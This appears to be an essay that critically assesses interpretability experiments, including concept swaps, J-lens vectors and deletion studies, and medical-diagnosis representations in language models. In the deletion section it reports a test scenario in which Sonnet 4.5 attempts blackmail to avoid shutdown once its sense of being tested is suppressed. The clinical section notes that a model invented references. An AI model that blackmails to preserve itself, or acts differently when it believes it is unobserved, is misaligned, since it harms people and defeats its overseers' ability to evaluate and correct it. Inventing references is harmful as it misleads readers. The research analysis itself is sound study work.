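The second premise is hard to guarantee because the vectors that researchers swap may contain more than the intended concept. For example, a "Texas" vector might also partly encode "Austin". Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that the model computes "Sacramento" after the swap in the same way it computed "Austin" before. The main objections to this kind of evidence challenge either the second premise or this assumption.

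### From Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues began with an attribution graph of the Dallas prompt and grouped its features by hand into "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Texas" group contains several features that respond to different contexts related to Texas, none specific to Dallas or Austin. One of the "say Austin" features is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers put it in that group because it strongly promotes the word "Austin".

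In the graph, the "Dallas" features, and to a lesser extent the "state" features, activate the "Texas" features. Separately, the "capital" features activate "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both make "Austin" more likely, partly by raising its score directly and partly by activating "say Austin". The graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and shortcut reasoning coexist on this prompt.

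The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. They had finalized the feature labels and groups before measuring any effects. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation.

Lindsey and colleagues found that inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. Haiku had given "Austin" a probability of 98%, but its most likely completions were now the capitals of other states, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Haiku seems to work out the state and the need for a capital separately, and then combine them.

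The changes in the features are weaker evidence than the changes in the answers. Lindsey and colleagues had to choose a layer up to which to apply each intervention, and they held the activations before that layer at their altered values. Within those layers, the effects on other features must match the direct effects in the graph, so a match there proves nothing. They therefore consider the effects on Haiku's output the most important check.

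Inhibiting "Dallas" also can't separate the two routes to Austin, because both start from Dallas. Swapping "Texas" for another place does better, since it leaves "Dallas" alone. To find features for California, Lindsey and colleagues made a graph of the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they inhibited "Texas" and activated the California features on the original Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They did the same with four other places, each time taking the features from a prompt about a city there. In every case, they set "Texas" to minus twice its normal activation.

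| City in the other prompt | Features added | Strength | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

No memorised link between Dallas and Austin could produce "Sacramento", so Haiku must be able to look up the capital of whatever state its features represent. The three places that aren't American states needed four times the strength of the two that are. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for those three places fit less naturally into the computation the prompt sets up. A feature for the Byzantine Empire at eight times its strength might also favour "Constantinople" in almost any sentence that calls for a city, so the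 California and Georgia swaps are better evidence.

Even these swaps don't show how much of the original answer came through Texas. Setting "Texas" to minus twice its normal activation removes its support for "Austin" and also pushes against the word. An intervention this strong could outweigh the shortcut from Dallas even if the shortcut had supplied much of the original answer. The swaps do show that the state features can determine the capital, which is evidence about the indirect effect. Measuring the direct effect would require changing the city in the prompt while holding the state features at Texas.

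### From spiders to ants

The J-lens allows a gentler kind of swap, which doesn't require a transcoder. Gurnee and colleagues take the J-lens vectors for two words, such as "spider" and "ant", and make them the columns of a matrix $V$. They then calculate how much of each vector the activation $h$ contains, and exchange the two amounts:

$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

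Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the combination of the two vectors closest to $h$, and $\sigma$ switches the two entries of $c$. For example, if an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the swap leaves it with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. The experimenter doesn't have to choose a multiple at this basic strength, because the original activation sets both amounts.

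Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token position of the spider prompt. Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the correct answer for an ant, even though the prompt still described an animal that spins webs.

They then tested 50 two-hop prompts whose intermediate concepts they knew. For each prompt, they picked a random replacement concept from the same category. They counted a swap as a success only if the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top answer, which random damage would rarely cause. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors worked substantially less often on all three models, which is further evidence that the J-lens finds directions closer to the ones the models use.

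The intermediate concept can be a planned rhyme or a word in another language, not only a thing with properties to look up. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming second line after "The soldier marched into the night", and "fight" appeared in the J-lens before the model started the line. The model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. They also asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, and when they replaced these with "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

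In a fourth prompt, the model had to choose between A and B after seeing a history of such choices that ended in A and a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. At the end of the "happy" prompt the J-lens showed words such as "repeat", and at the end of the "sad" prompt it showed words such as "switch". Swapping these between the two prompts reversed both choices. The intermediate concept is less likely to be linked to a particular answer here than with Texas and Austin, because "switch" can mean either A or B, depending on the previous choice.

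### One swap, many questions

If the model treats the swapped-in concept as the subject of the question, the same swap should work whatever the question is. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts that call for different facts about the same thing, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". They made the same swap each time, replacing the J-lens vector for France with the one for China. The model answered with China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. An association between "China" and "Beijing" can't explain this, because it would favour "Beijing" in every case.

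These prompts name France, so they test only the step from a concept to its properties. The model doesn't have to infer the concept first, as it does with two-hop prompts, but the swaps still often failed. Gurnee and colleagues used countries, months, animals and number words, with four relations for each category and twelve pairs of items for each relation. Of the 192 swaps, 76 (40%) made the predicted answer the top one. At double strength, 101 (53%) did.

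A failed swap can mean that the model doesn't use the concept, or that the J-lens vector is a poor match for the direction the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs of a poor match by measuring how closely the unmodified activations align with the original concept's vector. Alignment was highest for countries, whose swaps worked most reliably, and lowest for number words, whose swaps worked poorly. Most failures occurred where the vector was only weakly active before the swap.

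This is a good reply to the objection that swaps fail too often to support a general claim, because swapping a vector that is barely present can't test whether the model relies on it. But the reply also limits the claim to concepts that the J-lens already detects well. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers in some other way or represents them in directions that don't align with the vectors for the number words.

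Countries were also the easiest bridge entities in the behavioural tests without shortcuts, and years were among the hardest. The two results may have different explanations, because the tests measure different things. A model might use a year as an intermediate concept in a form that the J-lens can't read, or it might fail to retrieve the year at all.

### Whether the swap brings in the answer

The "spider" vector might contain some of the "8" vector. If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" would also swap some "8" for some "6", and the answer would change even if the model never used the animal to find the number of legs. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers a more elaborate version of this worry in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

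His example is a prompt that asks for the capital city of the country that makes champagne. The model might work out from "champagne" that the answer has something to do with France, and from "capital city" that it is a capital. If the vector for Paris is roughly a general "Frenchness" plus a direction for capital cities, the model could add the two and get "Paris" without identifying the country. Swapping France for China would replace the "Frenchness" and so change the answer to Beijing. The result would look like two hops even though the model had done both parts in parallel.

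Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the intermediate concepts (spider for ant) worked only because it brought in part of the answer. If so, it should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answers themselves (8 for 6). They tried both swaps at different depths in Sonnet 4.5, and the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's layers. The comparison used only trials in which the swap had succeeded, so it doesn't cover the 30% in which it failed.

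Nanda thinks this result makes the "Frenchness" explanation unlikely. If the vectors for France and Paris worked through the same general concept, swapping either should have about the same effect. But in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept was significantly more effective. He considers the interventions on hidden steps some of the most compelling evidence in the work.

He and two junior researchers also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a J-lens made from only 25 prompts. On questions in several languages and on prompts with typing errors, they got results like those for Claude. They failed to replicate the poetry and arithmetic results, which Nanda says may be due to mistakes in the experiment or to a weaker model. On two-hop facts, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always had a larger effect.

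That last result is what the "Frenchness" explanation predicts. Nanda thinks the facts Qwen could combine were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are related in a simple way. He may be right, but then the same explanation could apply to some of the successful swaps on Claude, since a set of 50 two-hop prompts can easily include a few countries and capitals. The best evidence comes from prompts like the one about webs, where the answer is a different kind of thing from the intermediate concept, so we wouldn't expect the vector for "8" to be the vector for "spider" plus a general direction for numbers.

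### The small part of a concept that changes the answer

The J-space component of an activation (the part that a few J-lens vectors can reproduce) is always small, so the J-lens might miss most of what matters. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues split each of their probes for hidden concepts into its J-space component and the rest, then repeated the swap on 90 two-hop prompts with each part separately.

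| What they swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space component of the probes | 61% |
| The rest of the probes | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The smaller part had by far the larger effect. Swapping the rest of the probe still changed the answer in 28% of trials, but this fell to 6% when Gurnee and colleagues held the J-lens vectors related to the original concept at their normal values (last row). Without that restriction, later layers must often have used the rest of the probe to rebuild the new concept in the J-space, which then changed the answer. Most of the effect of the rest of the probe therefore seems to pass through the J-space.

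The definition of a J-lens vector doesn't guarantee that later layers will use it to look up a capital. Gurnee and colleagues chose these vectors for their effect on the model's output, so the vector for "China" makes the model more likely to output "China", but on a two-hop prompt the model has to output something else.

The definition matters more in a related experiment, where the concept is itself the answer. When asked to think of a sport and then name it, Sonnet 4.5 said "Soccer", and after a swap it said "Rugby". Across many categories, swapping only the J-space component put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping only the rest of the representation did so in 5%. That 5% fell to zero when the J-space was held fixed. J-lens vectors are supposed to be the ones that lead the model to say a word, so this result confirms that the lens works as intended,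 but it is less informative about reasoning.

### Deleting the J-space as a whole

A swap tests one concept on one prompt. To see which abilities depend on J-lens vectors in general, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active ones at every token position, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was likely to output next, to disturb its hidden steps more than its choice of words. They ran light, medium and heavy versions, which covered different ranges of layers.

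Heavy deletion took Sonnet 4.5 from almost always right on the two-hop prompts to almost always wrong. On ordinary text, the deletion changed the model's next-word predictions much less. Where it did change them, the prediction often depended on something the text implied but didn't state. For instance, the right continuation of one passage depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. With the J-space deleted, the model gave a plausible but more generic continuation.

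Across fourteen tasks, the damage was very uneven:

| Little or no effect, even with heavy deletion | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Two-hop questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Trivia questions |
| Finding the answer in a passage | Analogies |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation, summaries and sonnets |

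Gurnee and colleagues used Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, without any deletion as a reference. On mathematics problems, the model did much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that when the steps are written down, the model doesn't have to hold them internally.

They interpret the pattern as a difference between flexible reasoning, which needs the J-space, and more automatic processing, which doesn't. The table also fits a simpler description. The model chooses from a few options or copies something from the prompt in every task on the left, and produces its own words in every task on the right. Trivia questions usually need only one hop, yet performance fell on them and not on multiple-choice exam questions. The mathematics result counts against the simpler description, because written solutions also consist of the model's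 own words. Still, a drop in performance after such a broad deletion is poor evidence that a task involves an intermediate concept, and the swaps are much better evidence.

Deletion is even harder to interpret when the model writes a long answer. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens while the model was still reading. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the vectors for these and related words, the share of replies that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. This could mean that an unstated belief about being tested had kept the model from attempting blackmail. But Nanda points out that the deletion may only stop the model from writing such words,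 which could itself change its behavior because what it has written affects what it does next. The spider prompt avoids this problem because the model answers in a single token.

### A Spanish passage and the length of a line

A concept can be easy to decode and still have no effect on a task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in various languages, none of which mentioned the language they were in. They used four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depends on it, continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switches to another language partway through. On a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens in all four tasks. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared about equally often in each task.

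They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
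| Does the passage switch languages? | Yes | Yes |

The passage in the last row contained a French sentence. The model still detected it after the swap, although a model that treated the whole passage as French should have found nothing unusual.

The question about a famous author takes two hops, from the passage to its language and from the language to an author. The swap changed the answer to an author who fits the new language. Continuing the passage also requires the information that it is in Spanish, but the model doesn't get this from the "Spanish" vector that the experimenters changed. It might use other directions, or information at the positions of the passage itself, which the swap left alone. Decoding "Spanish" from the activations would not, by itself, have shown that the model uses this vector to name an author but not to continue the passage.

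The opposite can also happen. To continue a text with line breaks at a regular width, a model has to track the length of the current line. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 such passages, and it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the top words in the J-lens. When they swapped any count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties, the line breaks stayed where they were.

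When asked how many characters a line had, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the J-lens at twenty positions. After the swap, it answered "65". An exact exchange would have given 66, so the swap was a little imprecise. When asked for only the first letter of the number, which again takes two hops, the model answered "F", for "forty-six". Numbers appeared in the J-lens at even more positions than before, although the model never had to write one. After the swap, it answered "S", which fits any number in the sixties. The same pattern appeared across eleven passages.

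The model must have some information about line length in every version of the task, since it uses that information to place the line breaks. But it seems to put the information into a form that the J-lens can read only when the question requires it. An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't using a concept. The experimenter's choice of question also matters, because asking about a concept can make the model represent it in a new way.

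### Activations that never occur naturally

Any intervention can put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. For example, no ordinary text would set the Texas features to minus twice their usual activation and the Byzantine features to eight times theirs. Layers that never received such input in training may respond oddly, and the experimenter may mistake this for the model's normal behaviour.

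J-lens swaps are milder because they add only as much of the new concept as the model had of the old one, but they don't avoid the problem. After the swap from spider to ant, the activations still contain everything about spiders that lies outside the two vectors, and the words "spins webs" are still in the prompt, so the model has evidence for both animals. Nanda adds that errors in J-lens vectors probably matter more for interventions than for reading. Deleting an inaccurate vector leaves some of the concept behind, and strengthening the intervention to remove the rest also adds more of the error.

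The best reply is that the answers are too specific to come from a malfunction. A malfunctioning model might output "7" or text about webs, but nothing would lead it to output the number of legs of the animal that the experimenters had inserted. This reply defends successful swaps well, but it doesn't help with experiments that only suppress a concept, because they predict only that performance will get worse, which a malfunction would also cause. The objection also helps to explain some failed swaps, since a mixture of spider and ant may not be clear enough for later layers to process as either.

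### Dormant pathways

A specific answer still doesn't prove that the model used its normal pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an experimenter can change the answer through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the state is Texas and −1 when it is California, but no later layer uses it. The second strongly affects the answer, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The activation is therefore $(1, 0)$ for Dallas and $(-1, 0)$ for Oakland, and the model must be getting its answers from something other than this activation.

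An experimenter now tests the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. It looks like a good "state" direction, because the amount of $v$ in the activation is $1/\sqrt{2}$ for Dallas and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for Oakland. To swap the states, the experimenter gives the Dallas activation the amount of $v$ found for Oakland:

$$(1, 0) - \sqrt{2}\, v = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1)$$

The second coordinate is now −1, which never happens on an ordinary prompt, and the answer changes. The model's original answer didn't depend on either coordinate, even though both premises of the argument for mediation seem to be true, since the direction distinguishes the states and changing the activation along it changes the answer. One way to expose the mistake is to replace the whole activation with the one for Oakland, $(-1, 0)$. This leaves the second coordinate at 0, so the answer stays the same.

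Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in real language models too, including on factual recall. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that some intuitively acceptable explanations also count as illusions under this definition, and argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. On this view, finding an inactive component in a direction isn't enough to dismiss the result.

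The danger is greatest when a program searches for a direction that changes the answers on a given set of prompts, because it may find a dormant pathway that happens to change them. Gurnee and colleagues instead built their vectors from unrelated text and used the same ones for every question. But the J-lens still selects directions for their effect on the output, so a J-lens vector could contain a dormant component. Reading "spider" from the unmodified activations doesn't rule this out, since the state can also be read correctly along the diagonal direction in the example.

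Vectors made by averaging activations are safer. Subtracting the average activation on prompts about one concept from the average on prompts about another cancels anything that stays the same in both. In the example this gives $(2, 0)$ or $(-2, 0)$, with no dormant component. Nanda notes that, for a chain of arithmetic, these vectors had their effects in the same layers as J-lens vectors, which he thinks rules out many ways the result could be spurious. That agreement is for a sum with known intermediate values, so repeating the full comparison on prompts like the one about webs would test the two-hop results more directly.

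## How symptoms lead to a diagnosis that is never named

On the preeclampsia prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to infer the hidden concept from several findings instead of a single word like "Dallas". Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace the path from the patient's symptoms to the model's answer, then tested that path with an intervention.

### From the patient to the next question

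The prompt describes a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and asks for one other symptom to check. Haiku's most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine), both key signs of preeclampsia. After answering, Haiku added that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia. This explanation is weak evidence of how it chose the symptom, because a model can name a diagnosis afterwards that fits its answer. The graph covers only the computation before the answer, when the word "preeclampsia" had not yet appeared.

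In the graph, features for pregnancy, abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests activate a group of preeclampsia features. Lindsey and colleagues included in this group some features that respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", some that respond to discussions of its symptoms, and others that respond to any passage about the condition. The features for the word are the most informative because the prompt doesn't contain it, so the symptoms must have activated them.

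Pregnancy was by far the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure, while the other findings contributed less. A doctor would also weigh the findings unequally. Let $D$ be preeclampsia, $R$ a gallbladder disorder and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the findings. If the findings are independent of each other once the diagnosis is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(D \mid s)}{P(R \mid s)} = \log\frac{P(D)}{P(R)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(s_i \mid D)}{P(s_i \mid R)}$$

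Each finding adds a term, which is large if the finding is much more common with one diagnosis than with the other. Everyone with preeclampsia is pregnant or has recently given birth, but most people with gallbladder disorders are not, so pregnancy should add a lot. Pain in the upper right abdomen can occur with both, so it should add less. A feature's input in an attribution graph is also a sum over its sources, so a feature could combine evidence this way. But the same ranking could come from a cruder association between preeclampsia and any text that mentions pregnancy and high blood pressure, and one graph isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

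Haiku also activated features for alternative diagnoses, mainly disorders of the biliary system, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. These included cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. The preeclampsia features activated features for other symptoms that would confirm preeclampsia, including the two in the model's most likely answers. This path from the leading diagnosis to its typical symptoms would produce the same answer whether or not the model had computed which question would distinguish preeclampsia from the alternatives.

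To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the preeclampsia features in Haiku itself. The features for the confirming symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer changed to asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of biliary disorders. Suppression alone is usually weak evidence, but here the model still produced a sensible medical question that fitted the rival diagnosis in the graph.

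However, loss of appetite accompanies many illnesses, and the prompt already mentions nausea. The new answer could have come from a link between nausea and poor appetite, without any contribution from the biliary features. A better test would inhibit the preeclampsia features, strengthen those for a particular rival diagnosis, and check whether the model asks about a symptom specific to that rival. The researchers also inhibited features for the symptoms of preeclampsia, so part of the effect may have come from suppressing those rather than the diagnosis.

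### Three more patients

Lindsey and colleagues drew graphs for three similar prompts but describe no interventions on them. In the first, a 35-year-old woman develops a severe headache at the back of her head while at the gym, with nausea and dizziness, and it feels worse than her usual headaches. Haiku's output gave neck stiffness as the symptom to ask about. Features for headache activated features for sudden "thunderclap" headaches and for subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain. These made "neck" more likely, as did more general features for neurological symptoms.

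A group of features for the symptoms of meningitis was also active, although meningitis was not a particularly likely diagnosis. A doctor would treat meningitis and haemorrhage as competing explanations, so evidence for one should usually count against the other. In the graph, the haemorrhage features instead supported the meningitis features, as we would expect if the model had linked the two conditions through a shared symptom such as a stiff neck. The "meningitis" features may also do little more than detect such symptoms, in which case their label is misleading.

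The second patient is a 24-year-old woman, just back from a college dormitory, with a severe headache, confusion, a fever, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Haiku would ask whether she has a rash. In this graph, the simplest of them, features for a stiff or painful neck activated meningitis features, which made "rash" more likely. Haiku wrote that a rash would help distinguish meningitis from other causes, but the path the researchers describe runs only from meningitis to rash, with no comparison between causes.

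The third case is the least clear. A 45-year-old man has had a month of increasing tiredness and shortness of breath, and his ankles swell by the end of the day. Haiku's next question would be about chest pain. The graph contains features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in the blood supply to the heart. The heart failure features receive input from the swollen ankles and the shortness of breath, as expected. But the features for acute coronary syndrome receive only weak input from the listed symptoms, so it isn't clear why they are active.

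Chest pain is a good question here because acute coronary syndrome more typically causes severe chest pain than heart failure does. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had used this difference. Nor could they tell whether its choice was affected by the immediate threat to life from acute coronary syndrome, which Haiku gave as one of its reasons. Across these prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found some logical steps alongside many rules of thumb working in parallel, some less medically sound than others. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that such mixtures of more and less reliable mechanisms are pervasive in language models.

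### Telling a diagnosis from a cluster of symptoms

Much of this behaviour could arise without any representation of a disease. High blood pressure, headache and disturbed vision occur together in texts about preeclampsia, so a model could predict the third from the first two by association alone. A representation of the disease itself should also respond to the disease's name and to patients whose symptoms differ, and a finding that rules the disease out should deactivate it. It should also lead to facts that aren't symptoms, such as the treatment. These requirements suggest five tests, and the preeclampsia experiment addresses only two of them.

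| Test | What should happen | Result in Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Written name | The features active on the case also respond to the word "preeclampsia" | True of some of the features |
| Different symptoms | The same features respond to a patient with other signs of preeclampsia | Not reported |
| Selective suppression | Inhibiting the features changes answers about preeclampsia but not about meningitis | The answer about preeclampsia changed; no other patients reported |
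| Decisive finding | The features switch off if the patient is not pregnant | Not reported |
| Several questions | Swapping the diagnosis changes the symptom, treatment and risks together | Not reported |

Changing one decisive finding and keeping the rest of the case the same would help show whether the features represent preeclampsia or only a cluster of symptoms. If the woman were not pregnant and had not recently given birth, no doctor would suspect preeclampsia. Features that represent a cluster of symptoms, however, would lose only one input and might stay active. The strong input from pregnancy suggests that the preeclampsia features would weaken, but an attribution graph is reliable only for the prompt it describes. A second test could keep the pregnancy and make the blood pressure normal, which ought to strengthen the biliary features relative to the preeclampsia ones.

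Other studies show that models and sparse dictionaries can separate symptoms, but not whether the models represent a diagnosis behind them. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) found separable representations of three groups of depressive symptoms in Gemma 3 27B: mood and thinking, bodily symptoms, and suicidality. They were most distinct at layer 21. Someone could combine these signals into an accurate score for depression even if the model had no representation of depression as a condition. A doctor's diagnosis also depends on how long the symptoms have lasted and whether something else explains them. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) maps the layers in which several models store knowledge about symptoms, diseases and drugs. Researchers could use such a map to decide where to look for a diagnosis, but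 they would still have to test whether the model infers one that the prompt leaves out.

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studied a small model trained on coded health records instead of text. One of the model's features responded to high levels of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, together with a high white blood cell count. By one measure, this feature was the best single predictor of death in intensive care. But several diseases can cause this pattern of test results, so the evidence would not support labelling the feature "heart attack".

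### Clinical concept centers

One vignette can't show whether models represent diagnoses in general. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) looked for medical concepts in 11 open Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, using 8,617 discharge notes written by hospital doctors. Trained coders had already given each note codes from ICD-9, a standard classification of diseases. The researchers kept only the main code and used it to sort the notes into 17 broad groups, or chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system.

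For each note, they averaged the model's activations over all the tokens and passed the average through a sparse autoencoder to get a list of feature activations $z$. For each chapter $C$, they subtracted the mean list for all other notes from the mean for notes in that chapter, and used the decoder to turn the difference into a direction in the model's activations:

$$v_C = W_{\text{dec}}\,(\bar{z}_C - \bar{z}_{\text{other}})$$

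They call this direction a concept center. They also looked for the single feature that best separated each chapter from the rest, choosing it on half the notes and testing it on the other half. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a random note from the chapter scores higher than a random note from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best single features reached 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. Linear probes using the whole activation vector reached 0.90 to 0.93 in 10 of the 11 models.

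The notes named the diagnoses, so these figures don't show that the models inferred them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the full text of each note, including the section headed "Discharge Diagnosis", so a feature could identify a respiratory case from the word "pneumonia". Chapters were almost as easy to separate in the earliest layers as in later ones, which also suggests that the features respond to vocabulary, since the early layers have had little chance to infer anything. The researchers interpret this flat pattern as a sign that the model maintains the concept throughout the network, but features that respond to vocabulary would produce it too.

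They tried to rule out vocabulary as the explanation by giving the models bare diagnoses, such as "acute myocardial infarction". In the Qwen models, an average of only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten best features for each chapter were active. They conclude that the features respond to the clinical story and not to isolated terms. But the comparison is unfair because a discharge note has far more words than a bare diagnosis, and therefore more chances to activate a feature. Removing disease names from the full notes would be a better test. Notes from the neighbouring chapter activated only 0.3 to 0.6 of the ten features. Length can't explain that result, but different vocabulary could, since neighbouring chapters also use different words.

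Some of Haiku's preeclampsia features responded to the written name of the disease, which was a reason to think that they represented it. In the experiment with discharge notes, the researchers treat a weak response to the bare diagnosis as a reason to think that the features represent something richer. Both arguments can be right, but a disease representation should respond both to the name alone and to a patient's story without the name. This experiment tests only the response to the name, and most of the features fail.

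To test whether the directions affect answers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked each model to choose a note's chapter from a list of 17, then added the correct chapter's direction at the last token. They tried many layers and strengths, picked the best combination on half of the notes and measured its effect on the other half. The table gives the results for five of the models, with changes in the probability of the correct letter.

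| Model | Probability before | Change | Change relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.422 | +0.069 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.581 | +0.041 | +0.057 |
| Gemma 3 4B, before instruction training | 0.099 | +0.006 | +0.041 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma 3 27B, after instruction training | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |

The change was positive in all 11 models, but close to zero in several Gemma models. The last column can make a small effect look large. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model without instruction training, most of the +0.041 comes from the random directions, which lowered the probability by 0.035. The results for the Qwen models are stronger. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also checked whether the directions simply made the correct answer letter more likely. The directions were almost at right angles to the output directions for the letters,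 and adding those output directions didn't reproduce the effect. The Qwen models can evidently use these directions when someone adds them, but this doesn't establish that the models used them to produce their original answers.

Layers where a chapter was easy to read were not always good places to intervene. In one Qwen model, the same range of intervention strengths moved the correct answer's probability by 0.283 at some layers but only 0.022 at others, even though the chapters were about equally readable at both. In a more open-ended task, three models wrote out a diagnosis while the researchers kept adding the correct direction, which produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct chapters per hundred notes. For one model, the gain could easily have been chance ($p = 0.08$).

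Even a perfect result at this level would reveal little about individual diseases, because rival diagnoses often affect the same organ and can't be told apart by ICD-9 chapter. Heart failure and acute coronary syndrome share a chapter, so a circulatory direction couldn't show which of the two a model favoured for the man with swollen ankles. A pregnancy direction also couldn't separate preeclampsia from a miscarriage.

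The paper's list of ICD-9 chapters also contains mistakes. From the seventh chapter on, it pairs each chapter's name with the next chapter's codes. For example, preeclampsia's code begins with 642, which the list places under diseases of the genitourinary system instead of pregnancy. The prompt for the models includes this list, so they had to choose between options whose names and codes disagreed. The researchers probably sorted the notes by the correct names, since they list only 89 notes for the sense organs. The codes printed beside that name cover heart disease, which is much more common in hospital. The numbers of notes per chapter add up to 9,217, not the stated 8,617.

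### What the clinicians rated

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then tested whether the activity of a concept center predicts which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5 27B answered questions about bones, joints and muscles in three ways: with no assigned role, as a specialist in the right field, and as a specialist in an unrelated one. A senior resident in orthopaedic surgery and a junior medical student compared the answers in pairs, without knowing how the model had produced them. Before seeing any ratings, the researchers predicted that the clinicians would prefer the answer that activated the musculoskeletal direction more strongly.

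The prediction was right for 55.7% of the 194 comparisons in which a rater had a preference, which is within the range of chance. Agreement rose to 66% in the half of comparisons with the larger differences in activation and to 76% (38 of 50) in the top quarter. That rise suggests a real relationship, but the relationship may have more to do with subject matter than with diagnosis. Agreement was highest when one answer was written with no assigned role and the other in the role of the wrong kind of specialist. The raters complained that some of those answers brought in the other specialty, for example by overemphasising blood disorders in a case of back pain. Such an answer would produce weaker activation along the musculoskeletal direction simply because less of it is about bones and muscles. When the researchers compared the right specialist with no role, agreement was 48.4%.

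Two raters are also too few to represent doctors in general. They agreed in 58% of comparisons, counting ties as a choice. The student paid more attention to completeness, while the surgeon looked for technical errors. The researchers excluded three cases that asked about particular medical literature, because the model couldn't look anything up and had invented references. Excluding them is reasonable for a study of activations, but inventing references is one of the failures a doctor would most want to know about.

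### Sparse autoencoders trained on medicine

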